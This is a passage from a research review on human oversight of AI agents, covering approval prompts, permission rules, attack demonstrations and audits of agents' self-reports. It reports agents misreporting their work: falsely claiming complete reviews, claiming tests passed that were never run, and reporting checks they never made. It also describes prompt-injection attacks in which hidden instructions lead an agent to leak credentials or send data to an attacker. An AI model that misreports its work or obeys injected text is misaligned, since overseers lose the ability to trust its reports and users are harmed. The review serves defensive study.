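The new prompt made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the new prompt. A single sentence may compress a long chain too much, and Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram of how each file came from earlier ones. A graph would make sense here because the person needs to judge how the steps connect.

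A more serious uncertainty is what happens when the stated consequence is wrong or missing. Every statement in the experiment was correct. In a separate test without participants, the software that tracks where files come from detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, or 86 per cent. People using the new prompt rejected 73 per cent of such violations. If they caught none of those that the software missed, they would reject only

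0.86 × 0.73 ≈ 63 per cent,

which is about the same as the 64 per cent that people rejected with the log. That is a worst case, since people could still read the history for themselves. But a missing warning could also make them less likely to do so.

### Setting rules for consequences in advance

Asking people about consequences beforehand could save them from judging every action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and other errands. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

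One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven unrequested actions, to the person for a decision. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one | Prompts per person |
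|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 60% | 40% | 18.0 |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 54% | 46% | 10.0 |
| The person sets rules in advance | 40% | 67% | 10.9 |

The rules gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. They then approved most of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions the agent carried out in this group, people approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

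People who chose "never" weren't asked about those actions, so the people who did see prompts may have already been more permissive. That can't explain the whole result, because this group still had the lowest figures for blocked actions, and those figures include automatic blocks. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan didn't test this.

Yan recruited some of the people in the rules group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group's difference from the group that decided every action remained statistically reliable, but its difference from the group with the model did not. People also don't always object to an action that goes beyond the task. Even among those who decided every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

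The result is compatible with the finding on approval prompts. Hossain and colleagues told people what one particular action would do, whereas Yan asked people to make rules about broad categories. Yan's prompts described each action in the same words in all three groups, and a rule about "sending information" doesn't help a person see that a particular file contains the invoice rows.

All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable differences between them. But people who set rules let through about 1.4 more of the seven unrequested actions than people who decided every action.

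## Attack-scenario demonstrations and what they teach

An attack-scenario demonstration shows people where the trouble is, whereas in most of the supervision experiments they had to notice it themselves. The viewer picks a scenario from a menu, switches the agent's protections on or off, starts the run and watches each step. Some versions are closer to a questionnaire. In Okta's *Assess your agentic security architecture*, for example, a company answers questions about its own agents and controls, and the tool then simulates attacks on them.

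An attack demonstration can show that an attack is possible on the system shown, as long as the run is real. It may also teach viewers to recognise an attack on the screen. It can't measure how often a protection works, though viewers might form a view of that from watching. That rate is probably what someone choosing a product most wants to know.

### Two public examples

*See inside an AI agent under attack*, an undated web page with no named author, offers five scenarios that each run in under 30 seconds. In one, an agent doing research opens a malicious website containing hidden instructions and, with the protections off, leaks login credentials. One pane shows the agent's decisions, its tool calls and anything that was blocked. The other shows what the user would see, which during an attack is a normal-looking answer. The contrast between the panes is the most useful part, because readers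 can see why someone who reads only the agent's answers would miss the theft.

The attack scenarios follow a script and don't need a live connection to a model. This makes sense for a presenter, since a real agent might ignore the hidden instructions during the demonstration. But viewers see an illustration of an attack, not an agent being fooled by one, so they need other evidence even to conclude that the attack is possible.

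A developer's demonstration comes closer to a real run. In *I built a live interactive attack demo*, Dre presents seven scenarios for Cerberus, an open-source security layer for agents, and says that the protection software, event records and charts are all real. One scenario contains no attack. In the longest, an agent reads a dozen internal sources, receives an injected instruction disguised as a compliance notice, sends two legitimate messages to an approved address and then tries to send data to the attacker. Cerberus allows the two messages and blocks the attempt to send data to the attacker, so a viewer can see that it doesn't block everything.

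That block depends on a list of approved destinations. In the example from the approval-prompt experiment, the agent was about to send forbidden invoice rows to an approved auditor, so a list of destinations alone wouldn't have stopped it. Dre's post gives the expected outcome of every scenario, which helps readers follow the demonstration but leaves them nothing to detect. Viewers would get more practice at detecting attacks from unlabelled runs, some clean and some attacked, with the answer shown afterwards.

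### What five blocks out of five can show

Suppose a viewer watches a protection block five different attacks. If the protection fails against a share *p* of all attacks, and the five are a random sample, the chance of seeing five blocks is

(1 − *p*)⁵.

If the failure rate *p* is 0.45, the probability of blocking all five attacks is 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. So at 95 per cent confidence, blocking five out of five attacks is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 45 per cent. The same calculation gives the number of attacks a convincing test would need.

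| Random attacks tried, all blocked | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

Even the 45 per cent figure is too generous to a demonstration, because somebody chose the scenarios. If a developer tries 50 attacks, blocks 40 and builds a demonstration from five of the 40, every viewer will see a perfect record, although the protection failed a fifth of the time. If each viewer instead saw five attacks picked at random from the 50, only about a third of viewers would see a perfect record.

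Only three of the five scenarios in *See inside an AI agent under attack* show a control stopping the agent, and only one of those three is a prompt injection. Of the other two scenarios, one is a routine task and one holds a set of trades for human approval. The three blocks are scripted, so they provide no evidence about how often the controls fail. Even three blocks in randomly sampled attacks would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

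To measure how often attacks succeed, researchers let many people attack many times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, across 41 scenarios. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A demonstration with a handful of scenarios could not reliably distinguish those two models, since both would usually resist five attacks in a row.

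A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 5 per cent in 10 attempts and 39 per cent in 100. Real attackers also learn from their failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. With 10 tries at each forbidden behaviour, using a subset of the attacks, the success rate approached 100 per cent for most models.

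The clerk can't use these rates to predict how often an ordinary invoice will hijack an agent, because most invoices contain no attack and competitors work hard to find attacks that succeed. Newer models will also have different rates. But the competitions do count failures, and a buyer could ask for such a count instead of a demonstration. The most useful figures would come from running the same attacks with the protection on and off, along with legitimate tasks to measure how often the protection blocks something it shouldn't.

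### Do viewers get better at noticing attacks?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether these demonstrations help people detect later attacks or trust agents to the right degree. The closest experiments exposed people to compromised agents and then asked how they felt about agents.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed an attack and 2.7 per cent identified it correctly, although 75 per cent had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. The researchers propose using their platform to train people in security through simulated attacks, and report that over 90 per cent of users became more cautious after learning from the experience.

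The paper isn't clear about whom that figure describes. In the abstract, it describes people who perceived a risk, which would be about 26 people if that means those who noticed an attack. In the introduction, it describes people whom the agent deceived, which would be around ten times as many. Either way, the figure is self-reported. People who feel more cautious may still miss the next attack, or may reject good work along with bad.

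In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people watched agents operate websites in scenarios that contained privacy or security attacks. Their willingness to delegate tasks didn't change significantly for any of the six attack types. The paper suggests that people may not have realised they were watching attacks. This is a good argument for demonstrations, which point out attacks that can otherwise be hard to see.

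Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. A row of red "blocked" labels in a demonstration might likewise lead viewers to conclude that the agent is well protected, even though the labels show only that it attempted several harmful actions and that the software stopped those particular ones.

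### Experiencing a failure during training

Research on older automation better tests whether seeing a system fail makes people more careful. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and later excluded one who ignored the instructions. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two faults, while the other half saw it catch all ten.

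The students then worked for 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80 per cent of those who had only received the warning missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced a failure in training. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned group seem to have learned from one failure during the work roughly what the other group had learned in training.

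But the training didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern, in which students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm sounded.

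*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same kind of simulation in a larger experiment, with 88 students, to study how people respond to an aid's wrong diagnoses. Half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave wrong advice at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The researchers report a significant difference, though Fisher's exact test puts the p-value right at the usual limit of 0.05. Trust fell sharply after the early failure, then partly recovered as the aid gave correct advice. Among the students who worked longest, those who had seen the early failure checked more thoroughly throughout the two-hour session.

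These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. Both can be true if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. Some of the students who followed wrong advice had looked at all the information they needed to reject it.

The finding most likely to apply to demonstrations is that the effect is specific. A viewer who has seen a password stolen through hidden text may start looking for leaked passwords, but there is little reason to expect that viewer to notice €1,480 entered in place of €1,840, an error that involves no attack.

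Someone who clicks through a 30-second scenario also hasn't learned the system, isn't responsible for it and doesn't see an aid fail on their own task, as the students did. If every attack in the demonstration fails once the protections are on, the viewer's experience is closer to that of the students who saw the aid catch every fault, most of whom missed the first fault it didn't catch. A demonstration would probably teach more if it included an attack that gets past the protection, although a vendor may be reluctant to show one.

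People also seem to learn from attacks on something they built. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions to protect an account and tried to break into other accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account. When victims returned within a week of a breach, they changed their defence in 78 per cent of cases, and similar attacks then succeeded less often, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. The players weren't randomly assigned to see attacks, so other things may have contributed. Repairing a defence is also a different skill from noticing an attack in a trace.

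The same players reused 10 per cent of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03 per cent of similar attacks they had not received. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others, so the records did little to turn newcomers into attackers. Still, a public demonstration that shows the full text of a working attack gives that text to everyone who watches. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether describing the technique would be enough.

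### A field trial of phishing training

Phishing training resembles these demonstrations more closely in one way, since it shows ordinary employees what an attack looks like and is meant to help them recognise the next one. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested it on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, the organisation sent them simulated phishing e-mails based on ten messages. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error page with no advice.

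Averaged over the ten messages, about 13.8 per cent of the control group and 12.0 per cent of the training groups clicked, a gap of 1.7 points before rounding. The choice of message mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. Without a control group, a trainer who happened to send the password message after the vacation one could have credited the training with a large drop in clicks. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also found the training ineffective in a large-scale reproduction.

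The training might have a larger effect than the 1.7 points on someone who pays attention to it. Only people who clicked saw a training page, so the training groups included many who had received no training yet. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them.

People who completed an interactive exercise, with questions about an example e-mail, had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than people who were offered the exercise but hadn't finished one. Among people given static pages instead, each additional page completed was associated with higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues think the interactive exercise may have taught people something, because if diligence alone explained the result, people who completed the static pages should have done better too. But people who choose to finish a quiz may differ from those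 who choose to click past a page of text, so the trial can't show whether the exercise itself reduced clicking.

If the result transfers, pressing "run" and watching an animation may not be the kind of interaction that matters. The employees had to answer questions about what they saw. A demonstration could include a similar step by pausing before a tool call and having viewers decide whether to allow it.

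The trial's discouraging overall result may transfer less well. A phishing e-mail reaches the person directly, and they can learn to check the sender and the link. With a prompt injection, the person may have to recognise the attack from its effects alone, such as a message to an unfamiliar address or a file the task didn't require. That could be easier than judging a well-written e-mail, if the control room shows those effects. If the clerk's own display shows only the agent's final answer, having once seen an audit trail of an attack won't help much. People who seek out a demonstration are also less like employees interrupted at work than like the volunteers in laboratory studies of phishing training, which have had better results.

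UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends putting more effort into technical measures, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. The equivalent for an agent would be limiting which accounts it can pay or where it can send files, so that safety depends less on somebody noticing an attack.

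### How to test a demonstration

A trial of a game about online scams is a good model for the missing study. In *ShieldUp!* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play the game for about 15 minutes, to watch and read ordinary safety advice, or to play an unrelated game. Participants took tests on telling scams from legitimate messages beforehand, afterwards and 21 days later.

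A test for agents would show people a mixture of clean and attacked runs in the kind of control room they have at work. Beforehand, one group would watch a demonstration, another would read a one-page warning, and a third would do something unrelated. Some attacks should be of a kind the demonstration didn't include, since the spacecraft experiments suggest that the training would fail on these. The clean runs would show whether a frightening demonstration had also increased false alarms.

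The researchers could also ask people how many of 100 new attacks they expect the protection to stop, and then run the attacks. If people who watched the protection block five attacks expect it to stop 95 of the new ones and it stops 80, the demonstration has left them too trusting, even if they have become better at recognising an attack.

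## Comparisons of the display with what the agent did

A person can read a display carefully and still misunderstand the run because the display omits or misreports something. Researchers can look for such faults by comparing the display with the execution log, which requires no participants. Most of this work concerns the agent's self-report, which is often the main thing a returning user reads.

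Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made the largest comparison, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. For each session they looked for the plan the agent stated, the log of what it did, and its closing report. They sorted the planned steps, logged actions and claims into six types, including READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running a command) and NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere), which let them compare prose with tool calls.

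### Four measures on a run of ten actions

A longer version of the clerk's run shows how the measures work. The agent plans to find the message, download the PDF, extract the text, fetch the purchase order from a website, create a ledger entry and move the PDF. It then does the following.

| | Action | Type | In the self-report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the mailbox | READ | No |
| 2 | Opens the message | READ | No |
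| 3 | Downloads the PDF | NETWORK | Yes |
| 4 | Tries to extract the text and fails | EXECUTE | No |
| 5 | Extracts the text with another program | EXECUTE | No |
| 6 | Reads the extracted text | READ | No |
| 7 | Opens the ledger | READ | No |
| 8 | Creates an entry for €1,480 | WRITE | Yes |
| 9 | Moves the PDF | WRITE | Yes |
| 10 | Lists the accounts folder | READ | No |

The agent reports that it downloaded the invoice, checked it against the purchase order, entered €1,480 and moved the PDF. Three of these four claims match actions it took.

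Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions referred to ÷ all actions) = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Recoverability is how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and scored the list with F1. This score combines precision, the share of the list that is right, with recall, the share of the log that the list covers. Here the list would be NETWORK twice and WRITE twice. The log contains only one NETWORK action, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/10:

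F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.3 ÷ (0.75 + 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

Plan-execution divergence is how far the agent departed from its plan. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ planned steps = 1 − 5/6 ≈ 0.17.

The fourth measure, the repair index, is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

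repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ claims − LCS(report, log) ÷ claims = 4/4 − 3/4 = 0.25.

All four results would be the same if the agent had entered the correct €1,840. Divergence and repair also do not take into account what the agent acted on. If the purchase order had been a file on the clerk's computer, checking it would have counted as READ. Both measures would then be zero because the agent read something else at about the right moment, even though it never checked the purchase order.

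### What real reports left out

Across 5,115 sessions, average omission was 0.906, so the average self-report mentioned about one action in eleven. True omission may be higher, because a model matched many of the claims to actions and tended to accept too many matches.

Average recoverability, measured as an F1 score, was 0.202. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 does not measure the share of the log recovered. If everything on a reader's list were right, an F1 of 0.2 would mean that the list covered only 11 per cent of the actions in the log.

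Much of the omission follows from length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and each claim could match only one action. A session with those numbers could not score below

1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93.

Few people would want a report with 59 items, so the high average omission rate is not alarming in itself. After adjustment for length, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a short report is a poor warning sign of bad work.

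Agents skipped about 28 per cent of their planned steps, and their average divergence from the plan was 0.36, but divergence did not predict whether a developer later had to correct the code. A display that flagged every departure from the plan would therefore mostly draw attention to ordinary work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that agents' reports drift back towards the plan when the agents abandon it. The repair index, which measures how far reports lean towards the plan, had a median of zero across all sessions but rose as execution departed from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55).

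However, part of this rise follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair can't be positive. Each skipped step leaves more room for a positive score, whatever the agent writes. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. They could estimate its size by swapping reports between sessions and measuring how much of the rise remained. The drift may still be real. The clerk's agent, which reported a check that it had planned but never made, is an example of what it would look like.

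### When an omission misleads

A good summary leaves out most of a run. The clerk doesn't need to know that the agent listed a folder, for example. Zhang and colleagues found that most of a web agent's steps don't matter for checking its answer. An omission misleads if the missing information would have changed the reader's decision. If the second extraction program guessed at a smudged digit, a sentence saying so would help the clerk more than a list of all ten actions.

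Researchers need to know what the reader is relying on, which is fairly clear in a file review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on twelve models a set of files to review, such as the code of a payments service before release, and asked them to explain the scope of their review. Each set was small enough for every model to read at once. Software then checked whether at least one line unique to each file had reached the model, which is a lenient test.

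The agents missed at least one file in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they told the user in those incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

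Smyth and colleagues classify 80 per cent of the incomplete reviews as misleading, counting both silence and false claims. Counting silence seems fair because the researchers had asked about scope. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

A model sorted the agents' replies into these categories, so some labels may be wrong, but the file counts came straight from the transcript. A control room could also show a count, such as "31 of 40 files opened". This needs no judgement from a model, and it would help even when the agent says nothing about scope.

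Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine of the coding agents' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but a person with limited time should probably start by checking the runs that the agent says it finished.

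### Can a model check the claims?

Hardly anyone will compare every claim with the log, so a display could use a second model to do it and put a green mark beside each claim that passes. That model would need to be much stricter than the checker Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested. Of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, that checker marked 66 as supported, while a person marked only 36.

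The two agreed on 56 per cent of the claims. If both had approved claims at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 45 per cent, so the model did only slightly better than chance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the share of claims the model rejected.

The 99 claims were a stratified sample, chosen to include each kind of verdict from the model. The totals of 66 and 36 partly reflect how many of each kind the researchers drew, so they don't show how often agents' claims are true in general. The sampling has less effect on the share of green marks that would have been right, which was only 44 per cent on claims like these.

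A newer checker did far better on sessions from the same collection. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, labelled 435 reports by hand and found that 37 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They did not count a claim as unsupported just because the agent hadn't run a test.

They also studied claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and 69 per cent of these overstated success. In one session, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent edited the code and said the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back. The new code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each block of commands began with a comment. An activity feed would have shown the edit, which would have made the claim look supported.

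FaithDetector, the checker that Yang and colleagues built, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log, guided by a list of the ways agents misreport their work. On 419 reports it scored 93 per cent on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The better instructions helped a good deal, but the model also did fairly well without them, so the use of a stronger model may explain much of the improvement over Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's checker. The two checkers' scores aren't directly comparable, because FaithDetector was scored on whole reports and the other checker on single claims that were hard to match.

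If FaithDetector is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful reports, a score of 93 per cent corresponds to being right about 93.5 per cent of the time. Given 1,000 reports, 370 of them unfaithful, it would put a green mark on about 589 faithful reports and 24 unfaithful ones. About 4 per cent of the reports with a green mark would be unfaithful, compared with 37 per cent of all reports. The mark would be very useful if the detector were as accurate with other agents and other people's labels. An independent test matters because Yang and colleagues wrote the list of problems, labelled the reports and built the detector themselves.

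Even a perfect checker of this kind would catch only the invented purchase-order check. It would pass the claim "I entered €1,480" because it matches the log.

### Graphs that a model draws

Some displays use a model to draw the run as well as to judge it. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues) describes a tool that turns a log into a graph of agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and people. The software numbers the lines of the log and splits long logs into overlapping sections. For each section, a model lists the items and the relations between them, such as a task that requires a tool or an agent that uses an input. The software then merges the sections, removes duplicates and checks that every relation joins permitted types of item. Each box and arrow in the graph links to the log lines meant to justify it.

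A type check can't establish that a relation is true. An arrow from the purchase order to the clerk's agent would pass even if the agent never opened the order, since an agent is allowed to use an input. The links would help a suspicious reader find that mistake, because the highlighted lines would not show the agent opening the order. The links help much less when the model leaves out a step, since the graph has no box to click. Wu and colleagues report no test of how closely the graphs match the logs.

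*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests a similar system, CEG-Agent, which draws graphs of how errors in a failed run led to the failure. Its graphs of 100 failed runs were compared with reference graphs. The best version scored 51.6 out of 100 when near matches counted and 20.5 when they didn't.

The graph's order of events was completely right, but its causal arrows were much less accurate. They scored 42.4 with near matches allowed, and exact arrows from one error to another scored only 2.0. A developer could reasonably trust such a graph for the order of events, but should treat a claim that one error caused another as a suggestion.

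The scores are low partly because the task is hard. Models also drew the reference graphs, revising them until two model-based tools flagged no more problems. These graphs scored 71.5 against graphs that eight experts drew for the same runs, with near matches allowed. One failure may have several sensible explanations, so a score of 100 is unrealistic. But every arrow on the display looks equally definite, so viewers can't tell whether others would agree with an arrow that a model drew.

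### Pointing to the step that went wrong

A warning on a timeline points to one bad step, which is easier than drawing a whole causal graph. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding errors in 148 traces, and the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the narrower task of finding the earliest step in a failed run that, if corrected, could have led to success. Their method first looks for steps that contradict the instructions or earlier results, and must quote both sides of each contradiction. It then checks whether the agent later repaired each error, and chooses among the errors that still mattered at the end.

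The method found the exact step with the decisive error 34 per cent of the time on average across seven sets of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the best model that simply read the run. On coding runs with about 120 steps, it succeeded 24 per cent of the time, while random guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The method therefore narrows a developer's search a lot, even though the step it flags on these runs is usually the wrong one. A flag close to the error might also help. Qi and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better.

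Even a perfectly accurate display that flagged every error would show a developer several harmless errors for each one that made the run fail. Qi and colleagues closely examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired 62 per cent of the others. It would help to show which errors the agent had already repaired.

Qi and colleagues' tests and the CEG-Agent tests gave models only failed runs to examine. The scores measure how well models explain a known failure, but not whether they would flag an invoice for the wrong amount in a run that looked fine.

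### Displayed reasoning

The agent's stated reasoning is harder to check than its report because the log doesn't record why a model did something. Smyth and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2025 in which models' written explanations left out what had driven their answers. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) cites *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), which covers models that monitor other models, as showing that a monitor's verdict depends on which parts of the run it can see.

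People often see very little of an agent's reasoning. Only 11.5 per cent of the coding sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that this length fits summaries better than full reasoning.

Reasoning can still reveal a problem. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. It wrote "Answering using domain knowledge" and gave an answer that wasn't based on any page it had visited. A remark like that is a good reason to check the answer.

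### Linking each claim to a logged event

A display can show people the evidence for each claim instead of asking a model for a verdict. LEDGER does this with a graph that readers can follow from the agent's final claim back to the files, commands and tests behind it. The lowest layer is a copy of the recorded events. Above it, a model groups the events into steps and phases and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

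In one of Kim and colleagues' two worked examples, an agent added a function to a software library and its tests passed. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing items, added a safeguard and ran a second test. In its closing message, it mentioned one passing test run. The graph showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reader could see how much evidence supported the claim of success.

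Kim and colleagues say that the layers above the recorded events are a model's interpretation and can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They had no participants and did not measure how often the links were right.

HANSEL links a web agent's answer to the pages behind it, and its page selections have been compared with those of human annotators. The annotators had also chosen about 80 per cent of the pages it selected. It found 86 per cent of the pages they considered necessary, so a reader who looked only at its selection would miss about one in seven. Some of its highlights were also wrong because the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page. But links can make missing evidence obvious. For the bar in Philadelphia, HANSEL would have no page to show, so its evidence panel would be empty.

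A link also has to lead to an event that could verify the claim. About a third of the claims in the coding sessions were about outcomes, such as "All tests pass". In the session where an agent made that claim without running a test, it had run several commands that only searched the text of the test files. Linking the claim to one of those commands would make the claim look well supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it, and marking outcome claims that no action verified.

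The timing of a check also matters, because a later edit can make its result unreliable. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two test cases, but it had never run the final version of the file. A display could show this by recording which version of a file each test used and marking the result as out of date after any later edit.

Sometimes the recorded event is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the software that turns a tool's result into the text an agent reads. This text can leave out how much the tool searched, that a list was cut short, or that a value is an estimate. If the clerk's extraction program guessed the amount and returned only "1480", neither the agent nor anyone reading the log could tell that it was a guess. The paper gives a prompt for auditing each of these conversions against the code. Developers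 would have to do this before the run, because a link to the log can't recover information that the tool never passed on.

Links to claims also do little to reveal omissions. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only eight of its incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 54. A checker that looked only for false claims of completeness would flag the eight and miss the 54. To catch the rest, a display would have to list what the user's request required the agent to cover and show which parts have no matching event.

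A logged action doesn't guarantee the result, as the valve lamp at Three Mile Island showed. In the food order where the trace listed three items but the basket held two, linking "added to basket" to the agent's click would have supported the false claim, while linking it to the basket would have shown that an item was missing.

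## How people use these displays in ordinary work

A link from a claim to its evidence helps only if someone follows it. Participants in the experiments had a reason to look, because researchers chose the runs and asked them for answers or verdicts. At work, people decide for themselves whether to open the trace, what to read and when to stop. Interviews and usage data give some idea of what they do, though nearly all of this evidence is about programmers.

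### Spot checks instead of full review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) held hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 16 used agents several times a week. The researchers work at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into restricting what it could do and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterward. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, but a silent defect may not produce any.

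Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Usage data fit this explanation. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code (one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent) lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A live state graph is of little use in a 45-second turn. It could be much more useful in long runs, but the interviews hardly covered those.

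Many developers used shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They judged it by the plan or by whether tests passed, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often skipped planned steps, so the plan is a doubtful guide to what an agent did. Several developers pointed out that tests check only the cases they cover.

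Even a full review doesn't guarantee understanding. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted to being no judge of Go. A usage log would have recorded the thorough review but not the developer's limited ability to judge the code.

Others checked more strictly when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing how the code behaved. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This seems a reasonable way to divide limited attention.

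For large changes, one developer asked the agent to diagram how data moved through the code, then checked that the main parts were present and properly connected. Diagrams suit this kind of check, but because the agent drew them, they could repeat its misunderstandings.

People who noticed a problem couldn't always fix it. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A company that wants to know whether its alerts work should therefore record both when somebody notices a problem and when the agent stops. If a clerk acknowledges a warning within two minutes but the agent keeps filing invoices for another hour, most of the harm still happens.

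Interviews are a good way to learn about habits like these and the reasons for them, but they can't show how many errors people miss as a result, because people can't report errors they never noticed.

### Four engineers and a spreadsheet task

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. They had no time limit, and afterwards they answered questions about the work but could not look back at it.

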